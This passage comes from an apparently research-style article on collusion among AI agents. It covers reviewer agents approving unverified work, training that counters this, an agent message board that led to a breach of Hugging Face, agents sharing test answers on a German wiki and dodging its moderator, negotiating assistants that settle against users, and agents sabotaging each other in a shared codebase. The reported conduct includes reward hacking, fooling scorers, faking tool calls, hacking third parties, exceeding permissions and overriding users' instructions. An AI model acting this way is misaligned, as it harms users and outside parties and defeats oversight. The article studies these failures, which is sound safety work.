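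The open negotiation is explicit collusion, and one agent following the other's lead is close to tacit collusion. The parallel version looks more like correlated behaviour, since two agents that run on the same model and get the same discouraging feedback could each reach the same conclusion alone. Someone who read only the chat would have noticed the negotiations but could easily have missed the rest.

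The private reflections show the change of mind more clearly. Luo and colleagues examined the records that Shi, Zhang and Yang released and found that all 100 Claude Opus 4.6 agents and 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents had written a reflection relaxing the rule before they first accepted work without a log. When a Claude agent that had been rejecting work wrote such a reflection, its next verdict was an acceptance 97.2% of the time, compared with 0% after any other reflection. For Qwen3.6, the figures were 63.8% and 11.4%.

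Points alone don't explain this. When the researchers rewarded agents for accepting, whether or not the work was correct, mutual acceptance by Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72% to zero. An agent that cared only about its score would have accepted every time. Rzeczpospolita interprets the result to mean that agents broke the rule only when they could justify it by the larger aim of judging the work correctly. That fits the reflections, although the newspaper gives the figure for only one model. A shared reward seems to do the most harm when approval also looks like the right answer.

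Agents also needed to remember earlier episodes. Wiping their memory eliminated the practice, because each episode began without the record of rejections that had turned out to be "wrong".

### Collusion, or a sensible response to a broken process?

The agents have a good defense. Nobody could have both followed the rule and done useful reviews, and most of the work they approved was correct. If an employer required an attachment that the email system always blocked, a person would soon start accepting summaries instead, and few colleagues would call that a conspiracy.

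Approving another agent's work harms users when that work is faulty. In Luo and colleagues' run of Qwen3.6-27B, the percentages correspond to 145 acceptances in 200 verdicts. Twenty-six of the 200 pieces of work were faulty, and the reviewers accepted 21 of them. Approved work was therefore wrong 14.5% of the time, compared with 13% for all work. With so few cases, the difference is probably chance, but a useful reviewer would have made the error rate much lower in approved work than in all work.

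Suppose a service advertises that a second agent reviews every report, but an approved report is no more reliable than one that nobody reviewed. Most of the reports are good, so the approvals usually turn out to be justified, and the user comes to trust them. The user may be worse off than without any review, because they would otherwise have read the reports more carefully. The approvals also hide from the operator that the rule can't work. Constant rejections would have been a nuisance, but they would have revealed this on the first day.

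Alice and Bob had no way to report the broken rule except to keep rejecting. But in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents could report the problem directly. They received programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail, and were told not to cheat to pass it. An honest agent could report the test or submit correct code and let it fail. When working alone, 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated. In teams, 94% of those that saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat then cheated too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

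So agents don't always break the rules when a process is broken, and they sometimes break them even when an honest answer is available. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how a violation spreads than of how often one starts. Agents can also object to each other's cheating. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on mathematical proofs and one found a way to fool the automatic proof checker. The trick spread, but some agents examined suspicious proofs, warned the others and filed complaints. The agents were competing for problems, which may have given them more reason to object than Alice and Bob had.

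The objection is largely right about how the practice begins. Accepting a good summary when the log can't arrive is a reasonable adaptation, even though it breaks the rule. The practice still counts as collusion where the agents agreed on it or followed each other's lead, because they gained points, the rule forbade it and somebody would have to deal with the 21 faulty approvals. The excuse would be stronger if the agents followed the rule again once they no longer had a reason to break it.

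### When the reason disappears

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this in a slightly smaller version of the same game, with only code-checking tasks and two messages per agent instead of five. Pairs played for points until both agents had accepted without the log twice. Cahyono then saved the transcript and resumed it several times, changing one thing each time. All continuations of a transcript shared the same history, so differences in how the pairs had begun couldn't explain the results. Each of three models had 15 saved transcripts, and most continuations lasted up to five episodes. The table shows the share of those episodes in which both agents accepted.

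| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents informed | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
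| One agent replaced, reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward didn't collude once in ten episodes, so the reward was needed to start the collusion. Collusion could continue without it, though. After reading that the points had ended, one Gemini agent wrote "Now, with no rewards, I'm torn", and accepted anyway. Penalizing each acceptance without the log made no reliable difference by itself. The penalty worked well only for GPT-6-Luna, and only with a message that named the violation.

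In the rows without a reward, collusion falls to zero after one agent is replaced, but only because an episode counts as collusive when both agents accept, and the new agent always rejected. The agent that stayed went on accepting unverified work in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. An operator who replaced one agent and then counted only mutual approvals would have missed this.

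While the reward continued, the newcomer also learned to accept. GPT-6-Luna pairs with one old member were colluding regularly again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always returned to collusion, with or without an old member. Collusion also re-formed in 69 of 90 runs in which a different model was brought in.

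Wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion every time. Removing only part of the memory often didn't, and the part that mattered varied by model. Without the old chat messages, GPT-6-Luna pairs stopped colluding and Gemini pairs did so in 45% of episodes, but DeepSeek pairs carried on exactly as before. In a small pilot, GPT-6-Luna agents that could remember only their last five episodes gradually stopped accepting as the episodes with a reward dropped out of memory.

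The most encouraging result came after Cahyono fixed the channel by removing its character limit and planted faults in Bob's work. Alice read the logs and accepted faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases across the three models. Agents with wiped memories accepted none.

This makes it hard to describe the agents as loyal to each other. In a further pilot with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked agents whether the full log had arrived, and their partner would lose 10 points if they truthfully said "no". None of the 60 answers from colluding agents was a lie. They also rarely accepted work when the partner admitted that it might be wrong (2 of 27 cases). They had learned only that a summary is good enough. Cahyono treats the start of the practice as an adaptation and its persistence as the problem, which seems right. The agents kept a belief after the conditions that made it reasonable had changed, and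 they applied it to a new partner who had done nothing to earn their trust.

These rates may overstate how persistent collusion is, because Cahyono selected pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes and gave the agents full transcripts of their past episodes. The type of task matters too. When GPT-6-Luna pairs searched databases instead of checking code, telling them that the reward had stopped reduced mutual acceptance to 1 episode in 25.

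### Training reviewers to wait for the evidence

An operator can repair the process only if they know what is wrong with it. Luo and colleagues instead tried to change the agents so that they would follow the rule even with a full memory and the same discouraging feedback.

An obvious approach would be to train agents with a heavy penalty for approving faulty work. The trouble is in choosing its size. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one costs 1, with an additional penalty λ for accepting faulty work. Without the log, an agent can expect

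accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ), reject: (1 − p) − p.

Accepting still yields more reward on average as long as the penalty λ is below (4p − 2) / (1 − p), where p is the probability that a partner is right. The penalty has to exceed about 11 if partners are right 87% of the time, and 36 if they are right 95% of the time. A penalty that worked for one generation of agents would be too small for the next if the newer agents were right more often.

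PROVE (Protocol Reinforcement from Verified Evidence) avoids this by basing the training reward on whether the evidence arrived. If the reviewing agent has the complete log, a correct verdict scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1. If it doesn't, accepting scores −1 and rejecting scores 0, however good the partner's work is. An agent that always rejects therefore misses the points it could get by checking properly. The method also rewards agents for solving their own tasks, because a version without this reward made them worse at those tasks.

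Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B in this way on 192 interactions of six episodes each. On ten task sequences held out of training, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65% to 1%. The agents solved 86.5% of their own tasks, compared with 87% before. The improvement held when the researchers reworded the rule or changed the message limit. It also held with an untrained partner. The trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, while its partner did so in 69%.

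The 1% is a single episode. One agent had rejected seven times and had been told after six of those verdicts that it was wrong. It then wrote that it might "simply accept her task if she accepts mine". Both agents accepted in the next episode and returned to the rule in the one after that.

A larger weakness appears in the version of the game that is closer to a working product, where messages were long enough to carry the log. The trained model still accepted work without a complete log in 33% of its verdicts, down from 47.5%. The 33% is partly due to a strict measurement, which rejected some complete logs because their format was slightly different. With a more forgiving measurement, the share was 21%.

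The training also improved the reviews less than it first appears. Across both versions of the game, the trained agents rejected 70% of faulty work, up from 25%, but most of that gain came from the version in which no log could arrive, where they rejected almost everything. Where the log could be sent, the published figures imply that they caught 13 of 28 faulty pieces, compared with 8 of 26 before training. Cahyono's agents did far better with a repaired channel, but they had the complete logs, and the faults were planted, which may have made them easier to spot than genuine mistakes.

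The method also needs a check, outside the agents' control, that the evidence really arrived. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents faked tool calls in their own transcripts, and a reviewer trained to trust a complete log would have accepted them as proof. Luo and colleagues suggest digitally signing tool outputs, or keeping logs that agents can add to but not edit.

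## Agents that share answers through channels nobody intended

The researchers had given Alice and Bob a chat. In 2026, agents whose developers meant them to work alone found ways to write to each other, and hundreds of them later attacked another company.

### What a stuck agent gains

Developers often run thousands of agents at once, each in its own sandbox and with its own task. But the sandboxes usually share something, such as a store of software packages or access to the same websites. If agents can read and write there, it works as a message board, whatever its owner built it for. The agents don't have to run at the same time or know about each other. During training runs, OpenAI found cases where an agent saved a note, often for its own later use, and another agent came across it and inferred that others were present.

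Reading such notes helps an agent most when it is stuck. Suppose 50 agents face the same question, and each has a 5% chance of finding the answer by itself. The chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

An agent that can read what the others found therefore succeeds about 92% of the time instead of 5%, if whoever finds the answer posts it. An agent that can easily solve its task gains almost nothing from reading the board, so a board like this mainly attracts agents that have tried the intended way and failed.

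An unintended channel also favours cheating, because a way to fool the scoring program helps every agent that the program scores, while the answer to one task helps only the agents that have the same task.

An agent has a clearer reason to post a request than to post anything else. A request takes little effort and may bring help, whereas an agent that posts an answer has usually finished with the question and may get nothing back. Yet in both of the large incidents of 2026, agents gave help as well as asking for it.

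### The message board behind the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face began in a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, called the flag. Some of the tasks are unintentionally impossible because the flaw doesn't give access to the flag.

According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

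*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the incident from the board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts. The three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, studied these during six days at OpenAI. The main board started on 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task asked for help in OpenAI's package store. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found it. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files. They posted many questions and requests on the first evening, but later they mostly shared information, most of it about cheating.

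The agents on the board soon divided up the work. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and some recipients passed parts of their work on to others. The agents agreed on words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other, but conflicts still broke out.

Much of this effort was unnecessary. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They didn't submit these flags because they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had no such check, but the agents spent days looking for ways to get past it, and that search led to the attack. They hoped that records of other ExploitGym runs stored at Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked. OpenAI describes the aim more simply, as finding the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues consider learning about the scorer the more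 important motive, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution.

About 700 agents took part in the attack, most of which happened between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, took credentials that gave access to other systems, and copied four private code repositories. They also misused an account at a second company and broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud provider. None of those affected had any part in the test. OpenAI reports no effect on its products or its customers' data.

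### Ten weeks of warning signs

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion with its own agents until 20 July, 12 days after the board started and almost ten weeks after the first known request for help in its package store. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several signs or failed to act on them during those weeks. The table follows OpenAI's own account.

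| Date | Sign | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents went on using the board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, and staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | The package store failed under the agents' traffic, and staff found an unauthorised account in it | OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July |
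| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the test and, on 20 July, found credentials that linked it to the attack |

Most of these signs were side effects of the agents' cooperation, such as heavy traffic or a crash. The alert of 27 June was the best opportunity to intervene, because staff identified the message board two weeks before the attack. But OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board or see why it mattered. *Agents coordinating without being told to*, an analysis by the IT firm noze, concludes that detection worked but the decision that followed failed. That seems right, although the decision was easy to get wrong, because in a hacking test an agent that scans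 the network looks much like an agent doing its job.

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure everything the models could do. The agents ran without the reviewer agent that Codex uses, the standing instructions in OpenAI's products, or the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests in those products. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of some agents, but it had concentrated on those that wrote code for its staff rather than on research runs. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made that estimate when it already understood the incident, so it may be optimistic about an unfamiliar one.

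Outsiders can check only part of this account. OpenAI limited the METR and Redwood review to the weeks around the attack, and the reviewers did not assess the company's safeguards or its response. They also had to rely on AI models to search the transcripts, which were too long for three people to read. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls. All the fakes the reviewers found were small trials, but they can't rule out that they missed better ones.

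### The German wiki

Another group of OpenAI's agents had been writing to each other since May on DseWiki, a dormant German site for programmers that anyone can edit. Researchers working with Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, discovered this and published their findings on 4 September as *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Seetharaman and Satter reported it for Reuters the same day in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*.

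According to noze's summary, these agents were looking up US statistics, not trying to hack anything. They needed figures such as the size of the workforce in one state after another, and had only seconds to answer each question. Many received the same questions in the same order, so an agent that was further along had already seen the questions others would get next. One agent wrote, "If you are ahead on the same sequence, please append later states here." Between 11 May and 22 June, agents using more than 3,700 names left about 18,000 messages, nearly all on DseWiki. The number of agents may be higher or lower, since an agent could use several names and two agents could choose the same one.

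The wiki's moderator was the first to notice and began deleting pages in June. On 19 June, an agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and pointed the other agents to a backup page whose name began with ZZZ. But a moderator can recognise unwanted pages without knowing who is behind them, and the wider public heard nothing.

The Nightingale researchers found the pages in late August, about three months after the first successful edit, while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by agents. They recognised agents by the speed of the edits and by the technical questions, which resembled those in developers' tests. About half the accounts had names that suggested OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Anyone can choose such a name, but 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI has since confirmed the incident.

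OpenAI seems to have noticed much earlier. Two people told Reuters that its officials had known for weeks. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses tied to OpenAI, which the researchers took as a sign that employees had found the agents and shut them down. noze's timeline instead has the activity stopping on 22 June and 33 such addresses visiting four days later. In either order, the visits suggest that someone at OpenAI knew about the wiki some ten weeks before the public did.

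OpenAI first said it couldn't comment on a report it hadn't seen and denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. After publication, it called the incident misalignment, meaning that the agents had failed to follow human intentions, and said the incident resembled cases the company had already disclosed. It also said that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents and promised to publish a framework. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from the company. OpenAI did not disclose in its statement what it had known or when, so outsiders can't tell whether any monitor was watching these agents or flagged them.

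Agents made more than 15,000 edits to the wiki, harming the volunteers who look after it. Some also tried to tamper with the site, which Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London regards as attempted hacking. OpenAI disputes that description. The copying also hurt OpenAI, because a score an agent gets by copying answers from a message board is a poor measure of how well it looks things up.

The dates and totals will probably change. Volunteers have kept finding other sites that agents used, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). One of the original researchers told Fortune (2026) that the newly found activity extends before and after the period they first described.

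### Agents from other developers

Anthropic's agents have done something similar on a smaller scale. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a finding that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, announced in August. During the institute's cybersecurity tests, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate runs through public code repositories, and some used accounts that other agents had created. One also pressed the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Anderson considers this coordination less serious than the coordination among OpenAI's agents.

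Agents can also use a shared space to object to cheating, as some did in the Google DeepMind study of mathematical proofs. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, calls this "counter-cheating". Anderson knew of no agent that tried to report or stop the attack on Hugging Face, although at least one refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

The difference may come from how another agent's cheating affected the agent that saw it. DeepMind's agents were rivals, whereas an OpenAI agent with an impossible task lost nothing when another agent found a cheat, and might be able to use the cheat itself.

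### Why did the agents help each other?

One explanation is that the agents were seeking reward. In training, a model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it a good score, including behaviour that the developer didn't want. OpenAI found that the models involved in the attack had been rewarded for cheating during training, and that they cheated more as training continued. This would explain why agents with impossible tasks kept looking for a way around them and asked for help.

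Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own run but might teach the others something. Recruiters looked for agents that had little time left, or that had already seen the flag and so believed they could no longer score. One such agent, quoted in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." By that reasoning it had little to lose, but an agent that cared only about its own score would still have had no reason to volunteer. On the wiki, an agent advised others to post what they had learned before giving their final answer, because the session would probably end with that answer. Posting would use up part of the few seconds they had, and only other agents could benefit.

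OpenAI attributes this to training its models to cooperate. They learn to split a task among several agents and exchange information through a tool made for that purpose, and the company believes the habit carried over to situations without the tool. It examined a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant during the run, but more serious forms, such as passing data to other agents, increased sharply. The agents that started a new board on 8 July had also been trained while an earlier board was in use.

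This explanation fits the agents' behaviour better than reward-seeking does, but nobody has tested it properly. A training run rewards many things at once, and OpenAI doesn't report a comparison with a similar model that never learned to cooperate. Anderson suggests finding out whether Anthropic trained Mythos 5 in a similar way, to see whether different kinds of training produce the same behaviour.

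The agents also followed each other's example. Anderson cites an agent that gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue the attack. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and found that more than 90% quickly joined it. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but expected it to be useful and were inclined to help their peers.

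The 90% figure can't be applied to agents in general, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them and most of those that reached the board had already started looking for a way to cheat. They may have needed little persuasion. Vaid's programming experiment is better evidence that agents are influenced by seeing others cheat, because the GPT-5.6 Luna agents there rarely cheated until they saw a teammate get away with it.

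Thousands of agents may have ended up on the same obscure wiki through correlated behaviour. noze compares them to two strangers who have to meet in a city without being able to talk, and who both go to the most obvious place, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Agents that run on the same model are likely to find the same place obvious, and few public sites would have accepted their edits. Their cooperation became explicit collusion once they started answering each other's messages.

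These explanations are compatible. Reward-seeking explains why agents looked for a cheat, training in cooperation explains why they shared what they found, and seeing others do it explains why so many joined the attack within hours. How much each factor contributed is unknown, and finding out would require training models with and without each one.

### Outside the laboratory

Both OpenAI incidents took place in internal training or tests, not in a product that people use. OpenAI reports that models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the software and instructions of its products. That result is preliminary and concerns hacking, not the sharing of notes. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part in the attack, but it had fewer safeguards than customers get and played a smaller role than the internal research model.

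The wiki is more worrying for users than the attack in one respect, because looking up statistics is something they might ask a research assistant to do. If the assistant copied its answers from a page where other agents had left them, the user would be paying for research it hadn't done and might receive another agent's mistake. If it asked for help on a public page, it could also reveal what the user was working on. There is no evidence so far that this has happened with a consumer product.

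Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, lets AI agents post and reply to each other in public. Some posts have proposed languages that people couldn't read, but these posts are weak evidence of collusion. The agents' human owners can tell them what to write, and people have also posted while posing as agents, so a proposal for a secret language could be an owner's joke.

Wijk and colleagues could read the private reasoning of agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. The Nightingale researchers had only public messages, but agents probably wrote them, since a person is unlikely to have written thousands that quickly about the questions in a timed test. Someone reading Moltbook usually can't see the agents' reasoning or instructions, so they can't tell whether two agents that seem to be coordinating are following each other or their owners.

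## Agents that settle with each other at a user's expense

A shopping assistant, unlike the agents on OpenAI's message board, has a customer waiting for a result, and it may have to get that result from an agent that works for someone else. Both agents can finish their tasks by agreeing to something that one of their users would have refused.

### From a vague request to a poor deal

Suppose a shopper tells an assistant to get a good price on a washing machine and to spend no more than £400, which is what the machine is worth to them. The shop's agent offers it for £380. The assistant could get it for £340 by holding out, but there is a 10% chance that the shop's agent would end the talks instead.

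Accepting leaves the shopper £20 better off. Holding out gives them a nine in ten chance of being £60 better off, an average gain of £54. But the shopper never said how to weigh a saving against the risk of going without the machine, and an assistant might treat its task as complete once it has bought the machine within the budget. If it scores a purchase as 1 and a failure as 0, accepting scores 1 and holding out averages 0.9, so it accepts.

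Other numbers give the same conflict. Write s for the shopper's gain from the current offer, g for the further saving and q for the chance that the talks fail. Holding out is better for the shopper when

(1 − q)(s + g) > s, and therefore g > qs / (1 − q).

In the example, a further saving of more than £2.22 is worth the risk. An assistant that only counts purchases will accept whenever q is above zero, however large the saving.

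The shop's agent may have the same weakness. If it only counts sales, it would also have agreed to £340, so the price depends on which acceptable figure came up first. Both agents finish their tasks, but either the shopper or the shop gets a worse price than necessary.

The shopper then sees a receipt for £380, which is within the budget. They haven't read the negotiation, and no second assistant bargained for the same machine, so they have no reason to think £340 was possible.

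A poor deal like this isn't necessarily collusion, because the assistant may have bargained badly without coordinating with anyone. It becomes a disloyal settlement if the assistant gives up the saving in exchange for something, such as immediate confirmation of the order. The shopper pays £40 too much either way and can't tell from the receipt which happened.

Language models seem to settle too close to the middle. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares their deals with a theoretical benchmark for buyers and sellers who differ in patience, measured by the weight each puts on the next round. A buyer with a weight of 0.9 loses less by waiting than a seller with a weight of 0.4, and should get about 91% of the gain from the trade. The buyers' agents got 70.9%. When the weights were swapped, they got 40.2% instead of about 13%. The user in the stronger position therefore gives up part of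 the advantage, whether buying or selling. A habit of compromise on both sides is enough to produce this result, without any understanding between the agents.

### Sixty-nine people and four markets

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closer to showing whether people notice a poor deal. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without consulting their users. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the market that counted, where people afterwards exchanged the actual goods.

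The interviews lasted less than ten minutes, so the agents had to guess much of what people wanted. One bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Nobody knew about this difference until the end. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12.

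The sale of a broken folding bicycle shows why such a gap is hard to see. In a run where all the agents were Opus, the buyer's agent announced that it had up to $100 to spend. The seller's agent asked for about $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they agreed on $65. In another run, where Haiku was the seller's agent, the same buyer got the same bicycle for $38, yet the $65 deal looks like a sensible compromise on its own.

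A shopper would normally see only one of those prices. The participants saw their results from all four runs and ranked them before learning which models had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 preferred their Haiku result. If the model made no difference to people's preferences, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. Participants also rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was balanced. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku averaged 4.06.

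Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. The evidence is suggestive but limited. With 28 people, the study could have detected only a strong preference, and some people may have noticed a difference of two or three dollars without caring. The average fairness ratings could also hide disagreement, because ratings at opposite ends of the scale meant unfairness to opposite parties and would cancel out.

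People in the experiment lost money because one agent bargained better than another, and the experiment found no collusion. But if they can miss an ordinary disadvantage when they see four results, they would probably also miss a disloyal settlement when they see only one.

Giving an agent firmer instructions may not protect its user. In Project Deal, people who asked for aggressive bargaining did not sell significantly more, get significantly higher prices once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices, or pay less. Anthropic points to another study in which prompting did affect the results, so the question is still open.

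A better assistant may not be enough to protect the user either. In Anthropic's market, a stronger model helped buyers and sellers about equally. But in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which simulates consumer purchases, the seller's model affected the outcome far more than the buyer's. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, different buyer models obtained price reductions that varied by only 2.6%. If that holds in real shops, much of the result depends on the seller's model, which the shopper doesn't choose.

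### Would an assistant favour a seller that runs on the same model?

One participant in Project Deal let their agent buy a small gift for itself. The agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and mentioned that it was Claude. The seller's agent replied that a sale to "a fellow Claude" felt "cosmically correct". The exchange doesn't show whether this friendliness affected the price.

No published test seems to have isolated whether a buyer's agent accepts worse terms from a seller's agent because both run on the same model. The closest bargaining result is in *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), where most models closed more deals with opponents from their own series, with the strongest effect in Google's Gemini models. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports the same pattern. But closing more deals can be good for both users, and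 the 2025 paper suggests that related models may have compatible negotiating styles.

Comparing prices wouldn't be enough to show collusion, because models differ in how well they buy and sell. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the buyer's share of the gain ranged from 52.7% to 91.4% for Alibaba's Qwen models and from 37.9% to 41.9% for OpenAI's. A shopper whose assistant and shop both use an OpenAI model could therefore get a poor deal even if the agents weren't colluding. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) uses the same model for buyer and seller in every negotiation. This keeps differences between models out of its results, but it means the study has no negotiations between different models for comparison.

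Outside trade, agents do treat others from their own model family differently, and labels seem to matter more than the underlying model. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) had groups of 9 to 25 agents elect a leader or vote members out. When the agents could see each other's model family, they split into factions by family, although they had nothing to gain from it. They still formed factions when the researchers shuffled the labels, but not when the labels were hidden.

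The evidence on trust is weaker. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 models questions along with the same wrong answer from seven other agents. Models adopted the wrong answer in 13.3% of cases when they had no information about those agents, 16.4% when the agents supposedly belonged to the model's own family, and 6.9% when they supposedly belonged to another. Only the drop to 6.9% was statistically significant. Having the models reason in writing removed most of these effects. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, also found that models changed how much they contributed to a common pot when told that the other players were copies of themselves.

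If the labels had the same effect in a negotiation, a shop could exploit this by claiming that its agent runs on the same model as the shopper's. A test would have to vary the true model and the displayed label separately, while keeping the goods and budgets the same, and compare the prices.

Training a model against itself doesn't necessarily make it generous to copies of itself. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) describes a model that learned to play both buyer and seller by bargaining with itself. After this training, prices shifted in the seller's favour and the two sides closed fewer deals. When each side had facts the other lacked, the seller became less honest and the buyer more gullible. The buyer's user would lose from this even though the agents were working against each other.

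An assistant can also favour a shop when there is no agent on the other side. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) tested 12 models that chose items such as products and hotels for users. Each model preferred items from certain sites. When an item from a preferred site met one requirement fewer than an item from a site the model tended to avoid, the model still chose it about two thirds of the time. So an assistant that keeps sending a shopper to the same shop is biased, but it may not be colluding.

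### Three agents and one codebase

In a negotiation over price, the user loses some money, but an agent can also give up the whole task. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment on what agents do when their instructions can't all be carried out, based on behaviour it had seen in real use. It gave three copies of the same model access to one Python program and told each to rewrite it in a different language. None of the copies knew about the others. Anthropic watched them for four hours and repeated this 120 times for each model.

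Each agent quickly assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down each other's programs, and disguised their code as another agent's. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to have its Rust version identify itself as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's software would not interfere with it.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups: force, where one agent locked the others out; passivity, where all but one gave up; truce, where all three agreed on how to stop; and runs that never settled. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

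In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked out the others, then reversed this before they all agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that a more capable model isn't necessarily better at resolving conflicts, since it can also use force sooner.

The fights show what can happen when agents don't give way. Three assistants that never compromise on their users' instructions would leave a program that nobody can use, even though each user might want such an assistant. In the washing machine sale, a buyer's agent that insists on £300 and a seller's agent that insists on £390 will miss a deal that both users would have welcomed. Del Giudice and colleagues saw a milder harm in their voting games, where showing the family labels cut the success rate from 96% to 81%. Training agents to distrust every settlement could therefore replace one problem with a worse one.

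### Is a truce collusion?

In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents held a tournament in which they agreed to measure how well the program performed in each language and keep the fastest or otherwise best version. In one run, the Rust agent looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents accepted the result and dropped their users' instructions.

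Whether this harmed the losing users depends on what the agents would otherwise have done. If they would have kept sabotaging each other, none of the three users had much chance of getting what they asked for. A fair tournament would have given each a one-in-three chance, leaving all of them better off, at least before the result was known. But the agents could also have stopped and asked the users. Compared with that, the users who wanted Go and TypeScript lost their say in the decision, and the criteria had also reduced their chances.

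The tournament also does not fit the definition of collusion well, because collusion requires at least two agents to gain, and only the Rust agent completed its task. The two losing agents got out of a conflict, but that counts as a gain only if their objectives include getting out of a task that has become difficult. If they treat an agreed ending as success, then all three agents gained at the expense of two users who had approved none of it.

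So part of a truce can be good judgement while another part is disloyal to users. The agents were right, on any reasonable reading of their instructions, to stop the sabotage and remove the malicious code. But they had no authority to choose the language, which was a decision for the users or whoever was responsible for the program.

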